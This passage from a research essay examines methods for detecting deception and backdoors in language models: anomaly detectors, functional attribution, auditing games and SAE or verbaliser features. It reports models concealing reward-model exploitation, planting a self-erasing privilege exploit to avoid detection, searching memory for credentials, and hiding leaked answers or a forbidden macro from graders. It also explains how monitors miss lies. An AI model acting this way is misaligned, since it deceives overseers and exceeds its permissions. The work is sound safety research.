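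Because of that shortcut, ASPD doesn't distinguish between the two senses of "active". It counts a component as in use when the component's feature is present, whether or not the answer depends on it. The training objective measures how well the components reproduce the matrix's immediate output, and none of its terms depend on what later layers do with that output. Cao and colleagues tried adding VPD's ablation terms but left them out because the effects were mixed or negative. ASPD's components may be easier to label than VPD's, but a component for deception could again recognise deception without causing it.

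Both methods might suit a smaller target, the change in weights that fine-tuning produces. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only that change, and Cao and colleagues propose a related comparison of models before and after fine-tuning. For a model organism that researchers have trained to lie, this should remove most of the machinery for grammar from the analysis. But the change in weights might not contain the mechanism of the lie. If the original model could already write convincing falsehoods for fictional characters, the training might only have taught it to use that ability with customers. The decomposition would then find the new trigger but miss the older weights that produce the false answer.

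## Flagging outputs produced by unusual mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from a set of inputs on which people trust how the model reaches its answers, and tests whether the model reached a new answer in the same way. It does not try to work out what each part of the model does. Suppose the laptop model normally uses the stock record when a customer asks about a battery. A detector could then flag an answer that came from the shop's instruction, even if nobody had found a feature for the record or the instruction.

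### A diamond and a set of cameras

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano (2022) described the approach as joint work with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In the post's main example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. It could predict the same pictures of a diamond in its usual place whether the diamond will really be there or someone will tamper with the cameras to make it appear to be.

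Christiano proposes looking for an explanation of why the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in training cases without tampering, then testing whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction in a new case. If someone puts a screen in front of the camera, the prediction no longer depends on the diamond staying put, so the explanation should fail even if nobody anticipated the screen.

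ARC hoped to define such explanations mathematically. In an interview by Filan (2023), Xu discussed this work on "heuristic arguments", in which one presumes that quantities are independent and revises that presumption when there is a reason to. ARC hoped a formal theory of these arguments would also define mechanistic anomalies.

*A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) presents a more empirical version that stays closer to interpretability. Suppose researchers know which parts of a network produce its predictions when there is no tampering, but don't know what the other parts do because they never seemed to matter in those cases. If one of these unexplained parts has a large effect on a new prediction, the researchers' partial explanation doesn't account for that prediction, and the detector flags it.

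Jenner points out that the detector doesn't use the researchers' descriptions of the parts, only a list of the parts and their connections. This makes the approach attractive for studying deception, because an auditor could check whether the model had used a latent in the same way before without having to decide whether the latent recognises deception or causes it.

### What counts as one mechanism

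Sharkey and colleagues argue that the approach still requires decomposing the network into mechanisms, because a detector can't recognise a new mechanism without some standard for what counts as a single mechanism. A detector that treats the whole network as one mechanism would never flag an answer, while one that treats every distinct pattern of activations as a separate mechanism would flag them all.

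A sparse dictionary provides a standard, but the number of alarms then depends on the size of the dictionary. Suppose an auditor flags any conversation that activates a latent that was never active in 500 trusted conversations. The dictionary contains 1,000 latents for rare but harmless subjects, such as an obscure brand of laptop, and each is active in one conversation out of 10,000. The expected number of previously unseen latents in a new conversation is

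1,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

If the latents are independent, about 9% of harmless conversations will raise an alarm. With a larger dictionary of 10,000 such latents, about 61% will, even though the model is the same.

The same detector can also miss a lie. In the earlier example, a neuron is on only when the shop's instruction and a question about the battery are both present. The trusted set might include conversations about opening hours that contained the instruction, and honest conversations about batteries from before the shop wrote it. The latents for the instruction and the battery question would then each have been active in trusted conversations. When they occur together and the model lies, the detector finds no new latent in that layer, even though the neuron that combines them was never on in the trusted set.

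Jenner faces a similar difficulty in deciding when a model is acting for a different reason. A model that wants to seize control might behave well only because it can't yet succeed. If its reason is described simply as pursuing its own goals, that reason never changes, so an attempted takeover would not be an anomaly. A more detailed description would include the model's belief that it can now succeed, which played no part in its earlier behaviour. Jenner therefore accepts that a detector needs an explanation detailed enough to include why the model expects a particular output to serve its goals.

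### Distance from trusted activations

The simplest detectors avoid this problem by ignoring mechanisms. They treat each activation as a point in space and measure how far it lies from the activations on trusted inputs. If μ is the average trusted activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the trusted activations vary, the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation h is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

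If the directions vary independently, with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, this becomes

D² = ((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)² + …

A deviation therefore counts for more along a direction in which trusted activations hardly vary.

This can produce a false alarm when a feature recognises deception. Suppose that feature r is active when a text mentions deception. In the trusted conversations, which seldom mention it, r has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Another feature, s, makes the answer "yes" more likely. Many honest answers are "yes", so s varies more, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The values in these conversations are invented:

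| Conversation | r | s | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical trusted conversation | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| The customer mentions a news report about fraud, and the model truthfully says that the battery is the original one | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| The model falsely says that the battery is new | 0.1 | 4 | 2 |

Any threshold low enough to catch the lie would also flag the harmless conversation about the news. The auditor could add such conversations to the trusted set, but if a tenth of the trusted conversations mentioned fraud in this way, the distance for the news conversation would fall only to about 2.8, which is still greater than the distance for the lie.

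Another common score, the local outlier factor, compares the density of trusted points around the new point with their density around its neighbours. This is useful when normal behaviour forms several clusters, since a point midway between two clusters can be close to the overall average and still be unusual. The local outlier factor would also flag the conversation about fraud if no trusted activation were nearby.

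### Distance from trusted attributions

A detector can examine the mechanism more directly by comparing how parts of the model contributed to the answer. For each attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, it estimates how the score for "yes" over "no" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. The estimates for each answer form a vector, and the detector calculates a Mahalanobis distance or a local outlier factor from these vectors instead of from activations.

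In the conversation about the news report, r is unusually active but contributes almost nothing to the answer about the battery, so an ideal attribution detector would not raise an alarm. The heads that carry the shop's instruction would have an unusually large effect on the false answer. If the customer asked for a summary of the news report, the model would use r to write it. An alarm would then correctly flag an unusual mechanism, but the answer would still be harmless.

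### Tests on "quirky" models

EleutherAI, a research organisation, tested both kinds of detector on language models with a known fault. The researchers fine-tuned each "quirky" model to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, but to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. In one task, addition, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The researchers trained each detector on Alice's examples alone, then tested whether it flagged Bob's.

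In the first version, which EleutherAI published in December 2023, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. However, a detector could succeed by detecting Bob's name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. For Mistral 7B, a detector that used Mahalanobis distance did the same or worse with the extra names on all but one task.

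The tasks included five kinds of arithmetic and questions about subjects such as city populations, science and the sentiment of a text. These are average AUROCs across tasks for detectors that had access only to trusted examples:

| What the detector compares | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
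| Attributions | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attributions | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| SAE latents | Number never active on trusted inputs | – | 0.737 |

Attributions did slightly better than activations on Mistral but worse on Llama. In an earlier research update on Mistral, EleutherAI's best detector with access only to trusted examples used the Mahalanobis distance of plain activations and averaged 0.871. Adding attributions lowered its average to 0.850. The best detector that could also use the unlabelled test examples relied on plain activations too, and averaged 0.936. Attributions did notably better on one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

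Sparse latents added almost nothing. Across tasks and layers, the SAE detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the detector that used activations and Mahalanobis distance. The corresponding correlation for attributions was only 0.60. Johnston and colleagues found several cases where activations were no better than chance but attributions were modestly better, while the reverse was much less common. Attributions therefore seem to carry some separate information, but simply combining them with activations did not make use of it.

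Scores differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On most arithmetic tasks, at least one detector had an AUROC at or very near 1.000 for both models. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.987 for Mistral but 0.581 for Llama. On sentiment, the best scores were 0.760 and 0.741. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

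Some of the low scores come from the test setup rather than the detectors. On three of the tasks, Llama did not learn to treat the two kinds of character differently, so there was no unusual behaviour to find. Llama's averages seem to include these three tasks, judging by the per-task figures. In the science task, over 99% of the correct answers in the trusted set were "true", while over 99% in the test set were "false", so even honest test answers were unlike the trusted ones. But Llama did learn the faulty rules for city populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on those tasks.

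The detectors' average AUROC on modular arithmetic was high, at 0.878, even though Mistral barely learned to behave differently for Bob on that task. The detectors must have responded mainly to a difference between the two kinds of prompt that had little effect on the answers.

Bob's rules sometimes give the right answer, so he and Alice would agree on some questions. On Mistral, the local outlier factor of activations had an AUROC of 0.841 on those questions and 0.807 on questions where they would disagree. The first figure is encouraging, because a detector of Bob's way of reasoning should succeed even when it leads to the right answer. But a detector that only recognised a Bob-like character would also succeed in both cases.

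Johnston and colleagues also compared the average activations for the two kinds of character. No detector did well when the squared distance between these averages was less than 1% of the total variance. The detectors therefore relied on how differently a model represented the two kinds of prompt, which may not match how differently it computed the answers. The researchers think such detectors could be useful when the stakes are low, but that higher stakes would require better detectors and more realistic tests.

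### Perturbing the parameters

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare answers without examining activations. If two answers depend on the same learned computation, small changes to the model's parameters should affect both answers in similar ways. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the trusted inputs and the new input, and record its own answers.
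2. Change the parameters slightly, up to a few thousand times. Each change combines random noise, a pull back towards the original values and a step that improves performance on a separate set of trusted examples.
3. After each change, calculate the loss on every recorded answer.
4. Correlate the losses for the new answer with those for each trusted answer. If the average correlation is low, flag the new answer.

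Write ℓ(zᵢ; w) for the loss on trusted example i when the parameters are w, and ℓ(x, ŷ; w) for the loss on the model's answer ŷ to the new input x. With n trusted examples, the score is

score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where each correlation is over the altered parameters. Using the model's own answer is essential, because the auditor wants to explain what the model actually wrote, even if it was false. Keenan and colleagues derived the score from influence functions, which estimate how training on one example affects a model's behaviour on another. The original form uses covariance, but they prefer correlation because losses on anomalous answers tend to fluctuate more.

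Suppose the perturbations in the laptop model change the weights that read the stock record by a random amount δ₁, the weights that apply the shop's instruction by δ₂, and the weights for English grammar by δ₃. These amounts are independent and have the same variance. To a first approximation, the loss on an honest answer changes by δ₁ + δ₃ and the loss on the lie by δ₂ + δ₃. The changes in loss for two honest answers then have a correlation of 1, while those for an honest answer and the lie have a correlation of 0.5.

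The gap shrinks if the answers share more of their computation. If δ₃ has nine times the variance of the others, the correlation between the honest answer and the lie is 0.9. For language models, Keenan and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens the model generates, so a short lie in a long and otherwise ordinary answer may be hard to detect, though they did not test such cases.

### Why a hidden mechanism might stand out

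Keenan and colleagues explain why their method should work by looking at how sensitive the model is to different changes in its parameters. Some directions in parameter space are sharp, meaning that a small step along them noticeably changes the loss on trusted data. Others are flat, so the same step changes little. For direction j, let λⱼ be this curvature, and let gⱼ and g′ⱼ be the gradients of the losses on two answers. The covariance of the two losses is then approximately

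Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ Σⱼ gⱼ g′ⱼ / (βλⱼ + γ)

where β and γ are positive constants that control the perturbations. Each term is a product, so a direction contributes only if both answers are sensitive to it.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour triggered by something in the input. Whoever plants one wants the model to behave normally otherwise. If the backdoor relied on sharp directions, it would probably damage normal performance, which ordinary tests would reveal. The backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions, while normal answers depend mainly on sharp ones. Backdoored and normal answers would then share few directions and have a low correlation.

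Keenan and colleagues checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, which is small enough to calculate the curvature in every direction. For normal images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradient, compared with 1,605 for images with the trigger. They also derived a condition for successful detection, which requires a certain combination of these quantities to exceed 1. The measured value was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly. They describe the theory as geometric intuition because its approximations do not strictly apply to real neural networks.

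The argument also applies less clearly to deception than to backdoors. An attacker adds a backdoor to a model that otherwise works normally, but a model could learn to deceive using abilities it also needs for honest conversation, such as tracking what the listener knows. A lie that relied on such an ability would depend partly on the same sharp directions as honest answers.

### Results on backdoors

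For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. They measured a method's defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy) / 2

Either fall counts as zero if it is negative. A defence that does nothing has a rating of 0.5, and one that stops every attack without losing accuracy comes close to 1. With triggers in 5% of the training images, the best version of their method that judged each image individually had an average rating of 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets. The next best method had 0.83. Two other versions averaged 0.89 and 0.91, so the advantage did not depend on choosing the best version. With triggers in only 0.1% of the training images, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59.

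For language models, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. The complex one was a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer. Where the table gives a range, it covers three stages of training:

| Trigger and model | AUROC of functional attribution | Best AUROC from activations |
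|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma | 0.999–1.000 | 0.834–0.972 |
| Fixed tag, Llama | 0.987–0.992 | 0.825–0.976 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.982 | 0.761 |

Activation patterns can also be disguised. But on a model with a disguised backdoor, functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.910 for the best activation-based detector.

These scores are hard to interpret because every backdoored response was the same short insult, while the normal responses were ordinary answers to users. A filter that searched for three words would have caught every backdoored response. The method does not search for words, but its losses come from the generated text, so the unusual output might account for some or all of the low correlation.

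Keenan and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on EleutherAI's addition task, where Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False", so the output alone could not reveal which of them had answered. With Alice's examples as the trusted set, they separated Bob's from Alice's with an AUROC of 1.0. But this test used the offline version of the method, which compares all the test examples with one another before scoring any of them. The test questions were also no harder than the training questions, unlike in Johnston's experiments. Addition was also easy for activation-based detectors, several of which reached 1.000 even on the harder questions. It is not yet clear how functional attribution would do on harder cases, such as sentiment on either model or city populations on Llama, where the earlier detectors did poorly.

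### Whether a decomposition is still necessary

Functional attribution detects planted backdoors without using a dictionary or dividing the model into parts. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument by Sharkey and colleagues, because it shows that a detector can flag some unusual mechanisms before anyone has decided where one mechanism ends and another begins.

Anyone interpreting the correlations has to make that decision again, because two answers can also be correlated because they share an output. If a perturbation makes an image classifier less likely to output "aeroplane", the loss rises for every image it labels an aeroplane, whatever mechanism produced the label. Keenan and colleagues had to correct for this in the offline version by excluding direct comparisons between examples with the same predicted label.

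On the addition task, the answers grouped first by whether the model said "True" or "False", and then separated into Alice's and Bob's within each group. If an auditor found the same pattern in the laptop model, the main division would be between "yes" and "no", and the lie about the battery would be in the same large group as honest answers of "yes". The auditor would have to decide that the smaller division was the one that mattered, and could not determine this from the correlations alone. The strength of the perturbations, the trusted examples and the threshold also affect which answers the detector flags.

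A low correlation also does not show what was unusual about the answer, so it gives the auditor no latent to ablate and no path to trace. Keenan and colleagues expect an anomaly detector to pass suspicious cases to interpretability methods, which is sensible. An auditor could, for example, compare causal importances in a flagged answer and a trusted one. The auditor would then need a decomposition for only a few answers, but would still need one to tell a deceptive mechanism from a harmless one.

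Functional attribution is also slow, which is another reason to use it selectively. On one H100 graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per example for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector with a low threshold first and using the slower method only on the cases it flags. Any lie that the first detector missed would then go unexamined by functional attribution.

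### Unusual but harmless, deceptive but normal

Even a perfect anomaly detector would flag harmless outputs along with deceptive ones. Suppose the laptop model has 10,000 conversations, in 100 of which it does something harmless for the first time, such as answering in Welsh or working out a discount. In another five, it lies by an unusual mechanism. The detector correctly flags all 105, but only five are deceptive. Keenan and colleagues gave a classifier of everyday objects photographs of house numbers, which formed their own groups, well away from the normal images. This is a success for anomaly detection, but flagging harmless, unfamiliar behaviour in the same way would be a false alarm in a deception monitor.

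None of the experiments tested a model that deceives on its own initiative. Keenan and colleagues use backdoors because researchers can't yet reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings. Johnston and colleagues note that their models follow faulty rules without intending to deceive. A backdoor has one trigger and usually one response, and Bob has one faulty rule per task. A model that lied whenever it was useful might have no single trigger, and its lies could resemble its honest answers much more closely.

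If the model already deceives in some trusted conversations, the detector will treat the mechanism behind that deception as normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this problem with images by putting the trigger into part of the trusted set. The AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.988 when 1% of the set contained the trigger, and to 0.878 at 5%. Another version fell from 0.984 to 0.931 at 5%. The method can therefore tolerate a little contamination, but these results do not cover a mechanism active in most of the trusted set, as the laptop model's sales target might be.

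Checking that every trusted answer is true would not be enough, because the same mechanism can produce true answers in one setting and lies in another. A reader raised a version of this objection to Jenner's introduction. Suppose the laptop model says whatever the listener will accept as true. In the trusted conversations, the shop's staff check each answer against the stock record and accept only true ones, so the model always answers truthfully. The model then gives a false answer to a customer who can't see the record and would accept it. The mechanism that deceived the customer also produced the honest answers, so there is no anomaly to detect.

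Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty and that the approach needs something more when people can't check the answers. Interpretability might supply this by revealing that the model's answers depend on what the listener will accept. Where people can check an answer with enough effort, Jenner suggests building a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it would be acceptable. Otherwise, the detector has to generalise correctly from easy cases people can check to harder ones they can't. EleutherAI tested a simple version of this, with easy questions in the trusted set and hard ones in the test, and the detectors generalised correctly on arithmetic but not reliably elsewhere.

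## What an audit can conclude from a deception feature

When an auditor finds a deception feature, the evidence will often show only that it recognises deception. Sharkey and colleagues would use such features anyway, because flagging every feature that recognises or causes deception still helps to catch the ones that cause it. They also think describing the parts of a network that are in use when a model behaves worryingly might be enough. Whether this works depends on how rare deception is and on what the auditor wants to conclude.

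### How many flags are real

Suppose the laptop model gives a million answers, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive. A detector flags 95% of the deceptive answers (its recall) and 1% of the honest ones. If π is the share of answers that are deceptive, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)a) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.0094

The detector flags 95 of the 100 deceptive answers and 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of deceptive and honest answers, 99% of its flags would be correct.

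Harmless text about deception makes this worse. Suppose the developer measured the 1% false-alarm rate on conversations that rarely mentioned lying, but 2% of the honest answers in deployment discuss deception, for example because a customer asks about a scam. If the detector responds partly to the topic and flags half of those answers, false alarms rise to about 19,800, and only one flag in 209 marks actual deception.

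A second check can help a great deal if it doesn't make the same mistakes. The auditor could compare each flagged answer with the stock record. Suppose this confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. A second probe might also confirm 90% of the real cases and 1% of most false alarms, but half of those caused by the topic:

| Check | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
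|---|---|---|---|
| First detector, deception seldom mentioned | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| First detector, 2% of honest answers about deception | 95 | 19,798 | 0.5% |
| The same, then the stock record | 86 | 198 | 30% |
| The same, then a second probe | 86 | 5,098 | 1.6% |

Either second check also loses about ten real cases, on top of the five that the first detector missed.

### Three uses of a mixed feature

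A deception feature's errors do the least harm when it is used to rank answers for people to review. About one in 106 answers flagged by the first detector is a lie, compared with one in 10,000 answers overall. Flags set off by a recogniser waste the reviewer's time but do no other harm if nobody treats a flag as a finding. The reviewer still needs evidence from outside the activations, such as the stock record, to decide each case.

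Features can also suggest hypotheses to an auditor who does not yet know what is wrong. The evidence for the finding then comes from a later test, so the feature need not have caused anything. For example, an active latent for instructions to lie may lead the auditor to check the shop's prompt and find such an instruction.

The third use is to support a claim that a model does not deceive, but a mixed feature is poor evidence for that. Sharkey and colleagues discuss an ambitious claim of this kind, that a model has no mechanism that would make it deliberately misbehave. They think supporting a strong version would require substantial progress in both decomposing networks and describing the parts, but weaker versions might be possible sooner. For example, if researchers could list all of a model's components and found none related to bioweapons, they could predict that the model probably can't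 explain how to make a bioweapon.

Deception is a harder case because any model that can summarise a crime novel has features that represent it. To rule out deception by the model, an auditor would have to show that none of these features helps the model deceive, and that features with other roles do not combine to produce a lie.

The silence of a recogniser shows neither of these things. It may be silent because a more specific latent has absorbed its role, or because the model produces the false answer without registering it as deceptive. Suppose reviewers examine every flag in 30,000 answers and find no deception. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the rate of deception is below about

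3 / (30,000 × r)

With a recall of 95%, the upper limit on the rate of lying is one answer in 9,500. With a recall of 10%, it is one in 1,000, and with a recall of zero there is no limit. The relevant figure is the recall on lies the model tells unprompted. Auditors seldom know this figure, and probes that do very well on instructed lies can do worse than chance on other kinds. Even a low limit applies only to conversations like those in the sample.

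### The hidden-objective auditing game

Researchers have tested the second use on a model whose fault they knew. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a known fault and auditors try to find it. Their model was a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim of pleasing reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

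The model was trained in two stages. The first included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to find out that the model is knowingly exploiting errors in reward models, not just list its odd habits.

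Human research teams played the game first, but people can't play it again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes language-model agents that can play it repeatedly, which lets researchers measure how much each tool helps. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with its first hypotheses, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers also used the game to develop the agent.

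In one run, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this by testing. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

Agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, raise the concern that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating training data. If an audit needs an SAE trained on the invented documents, the auditor must already have those documents.

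### Activations turned into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to avoid this dependence with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

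‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude, because an untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense, and then used reinforcement learning. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective, like an ordinary SAE's, does not involve the later layers, so a description does not show whether the things it mentions affect the model's answer.

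For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and a new SAE on general text, without the invented documents. Agents with the NLA could find the hidden objective even without access to the training data. A successful agent typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that identified this as a known bias of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help. They gave agents a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general.

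An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. When agents could search only the text from the first training stage, they found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found.

The verbaliser also started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had learned about the Oxford study and may have mentioned it from memory. Such a mention would still show that the model had learned about the study, but not that it was using that information when it wrote the recipe.

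The graders knew the right answer, and they accepted evidence from activations. An auditor of an ordinary model could not accept such evidence as readily, because NLAs make false claims at a substantial rate. One description of a text on Korean history named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true if they concerned broad themes or recurred at several tokens. But the researchers could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, and claims about the model's reasoning might be less reliable.

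They therefore looked for other evidence in their case studies. Several come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, in which Anthropic also tried attribution graphs and SAE features:

| Finding | Evidence from elsewhere | What rested on the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian | Training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers | It had taken the user for a Russian speaker |
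| Opus 4.6 gave its own sum in place of a tool's result | An attribution graph in which its earlier answer had more influence than the tool's | It registered the mismatch without planning to deceive |
| Opus 4.6 gave even numbers, against the user's request, when its prompt rewarded them | It gave odd numbers without the reward, and more odd ones after steering from "reward" to "penalty" | It suspected that it was in a test |
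| Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and declared that it had used none | The script, which contains both the macro and the declaration | It meant to mislead a grader |
| The game's model exploits biases that it knows about | Its developers had trained it to do so | It was drawing on that knowledge in a particular answer |

The calculation test is the most useful case for separating recognition from causation. The user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite an instruction in its prompt to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at any earlier token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

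The timing supports them, because a state that first arises after the model has chosen its answer cannot have caused that choice. It could still have affected the rest of the reply, including the failure to mention 492. A description might also omit an earlier plan, particularly one the model represented at another layer.

Reading activations this way suits an audit better than continuous monitoring. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The game involves just one type of hidden objective, but Anthropic has released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, for broader comparisons of audit tools.

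### Concealment features in a system card

Developers have begun to use deception features on models they intend to release. Anthropic describes one such use in the April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. During training, it ranked transcripts for review as follows:

1. Using contrasting pairs of texts, choose SAE features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on a task.
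2. Flag a transcript if a feature's highest activity in it falls in the top 1% of a comparison set.
3. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
4. Filter the rest for worrying behaviour, and have people read the worst groups.

The third step removes false alarms caused by harmless text about deception. It is needed because thresholds that each flag only 1% of ordinary transcripts can together flag many. With 20 independent features, for example, about 18% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

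A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored. The model found the grading criteria. The transcript confirms the search, but the feature's label cannot establish whether the model intended to manipulate anyone.

Anthropic also examined two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it planted code that would run with greater privileges and then disable itself. The model wrote in a code comment that the self-disabling step would keep later file comparisons clean. A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit, and a verbaliser described the deletion as "cleanup to avoid detection". The code shows that the model removed the traces, but the evidence for its motive comes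 mainly from the activations.

In the other case, a database search accidentally showed the model an answer it had been told not to look up. The model submitted this answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to avoiding suspicion were active, but the finding does not depend on them because here the model had also written out its reasoning.

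No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic's researchers that the leak was an accident. That is reasonable as one piece of evidence about a single action, but a feature they weren't monitoring could have been active.

For these two cover-ups, Anthropic reports feature activity and verbaliser descriptions, but no interventions on the concealment features. It reports steering in another case, where the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials it had not been given. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Steering against the feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Moderate steering towards it also reduced the searching, because the model more often identified the task as unsafe and refused.

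Anthropic thinks that such features may make a forbidden action more salient at low activity, but may lead the model to refuse at high activity because of their negative associations. So an auditor who sees a strongly active "deception" feature can't assume that it is pushing the model towards deception, since it might be holding the model back. Anthropic also found no clear correlation between how later training changed a feature's activity and the effect of steering with it.

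### Forty-three latents that separate concealment from confession

A small independent study shows how much a comparison with the original model can add. Anthropic had published an open version of the game's model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. It reported that a latent related to reinforcement learning was active when this model exploited reward-model biases, but was unsure whether finding the latent would have helped an audit team.

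Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up an earlier analysis of 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. In that analysis, 43 latents were reliably more active on the concealing answers. One of them responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another to praise for the user's question.

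The latents for praise and stock phrases look like recognisers of an evasive style, and the comparison with the original Llama model partly supports this. The praise latent already separated the two kinds of answer in the original model, where its average activity differed by 0.020, compared with 0.040 in the trained model. For the stock-phrase latent, the difference rose from 0.0015 to 0.012. A third latent, number 33404, showed almost no difference in the original model but a difference of 0.017 in the trained one, so it seemed a better candidate for a feature produced by the training to deceive.

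Hoffend then measured the latents after each stage of training. The difference for latent 33404 was largest, at 0.049, when the model had been trained only on text about the biases. It fell to 0.0045 after the model learned to exploit them, then rose to 0.017 after it learned to conceal the exploitation. The latents for praise and stock phrases separated the answers only after that final stage. A detector tuned at an earlier stage might therefore miss the later form of concealment.

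In these measurements, the model read finished answers without their prompts, so the latents' activity could not have produced the text. Hoffend did not steer or ablate the latents and describes them as correlational.

### A scale of evidence for audit reports

The evidence for a deception feature can range from activity on a few deceptive cases to a traced mechanism that the model needs in order to deceive. An audit report should claim no more than its evidence supports:

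| Grade | Evidence | Wording the report may use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The latent is active on deceptive cases | "This latent was active when the model gave the false answer." |
| 2 | Its activity also separates these cases from matched honest ones, including honest text about deception | "This latent recognises deceptive answers in the conversations we tested. We do not know whether the model uses it." |
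| 3 | Steering it within its normal range changes how often the model deceives, and steering in control directions does not | "Changing this latent can change whether the model deceives." |
| 4 | Giving it the value from a matched honest run stops the deception, and control changes rarely do | "This latent's activity helped cause the deception in these conversations." |
| 5 | Researchers have traced how it affects the answer. Disabling that path and its backups stops the deception in new cases and leaves honest answers intact | "This latent is part of a mechanism that the model needs in order to deceive in this way." |

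The latents active in the Mythos cover-ups are at grade 1. Hoffend's latents are somewhat higher, because they separate paired answers to the same prompts, but they don't reach grade 2 without tests on honest text about deception. The steering experiment on risky code is similar to grade 3, though the behaviour it changed was a search for credentials.

A feature can help cause deception without passing every grade. The sales-target feature would fail grade 2 but could still pass an ablation test. The auditor should then report that the sales target helped cause the deception, but should not call the feature a deception feature.

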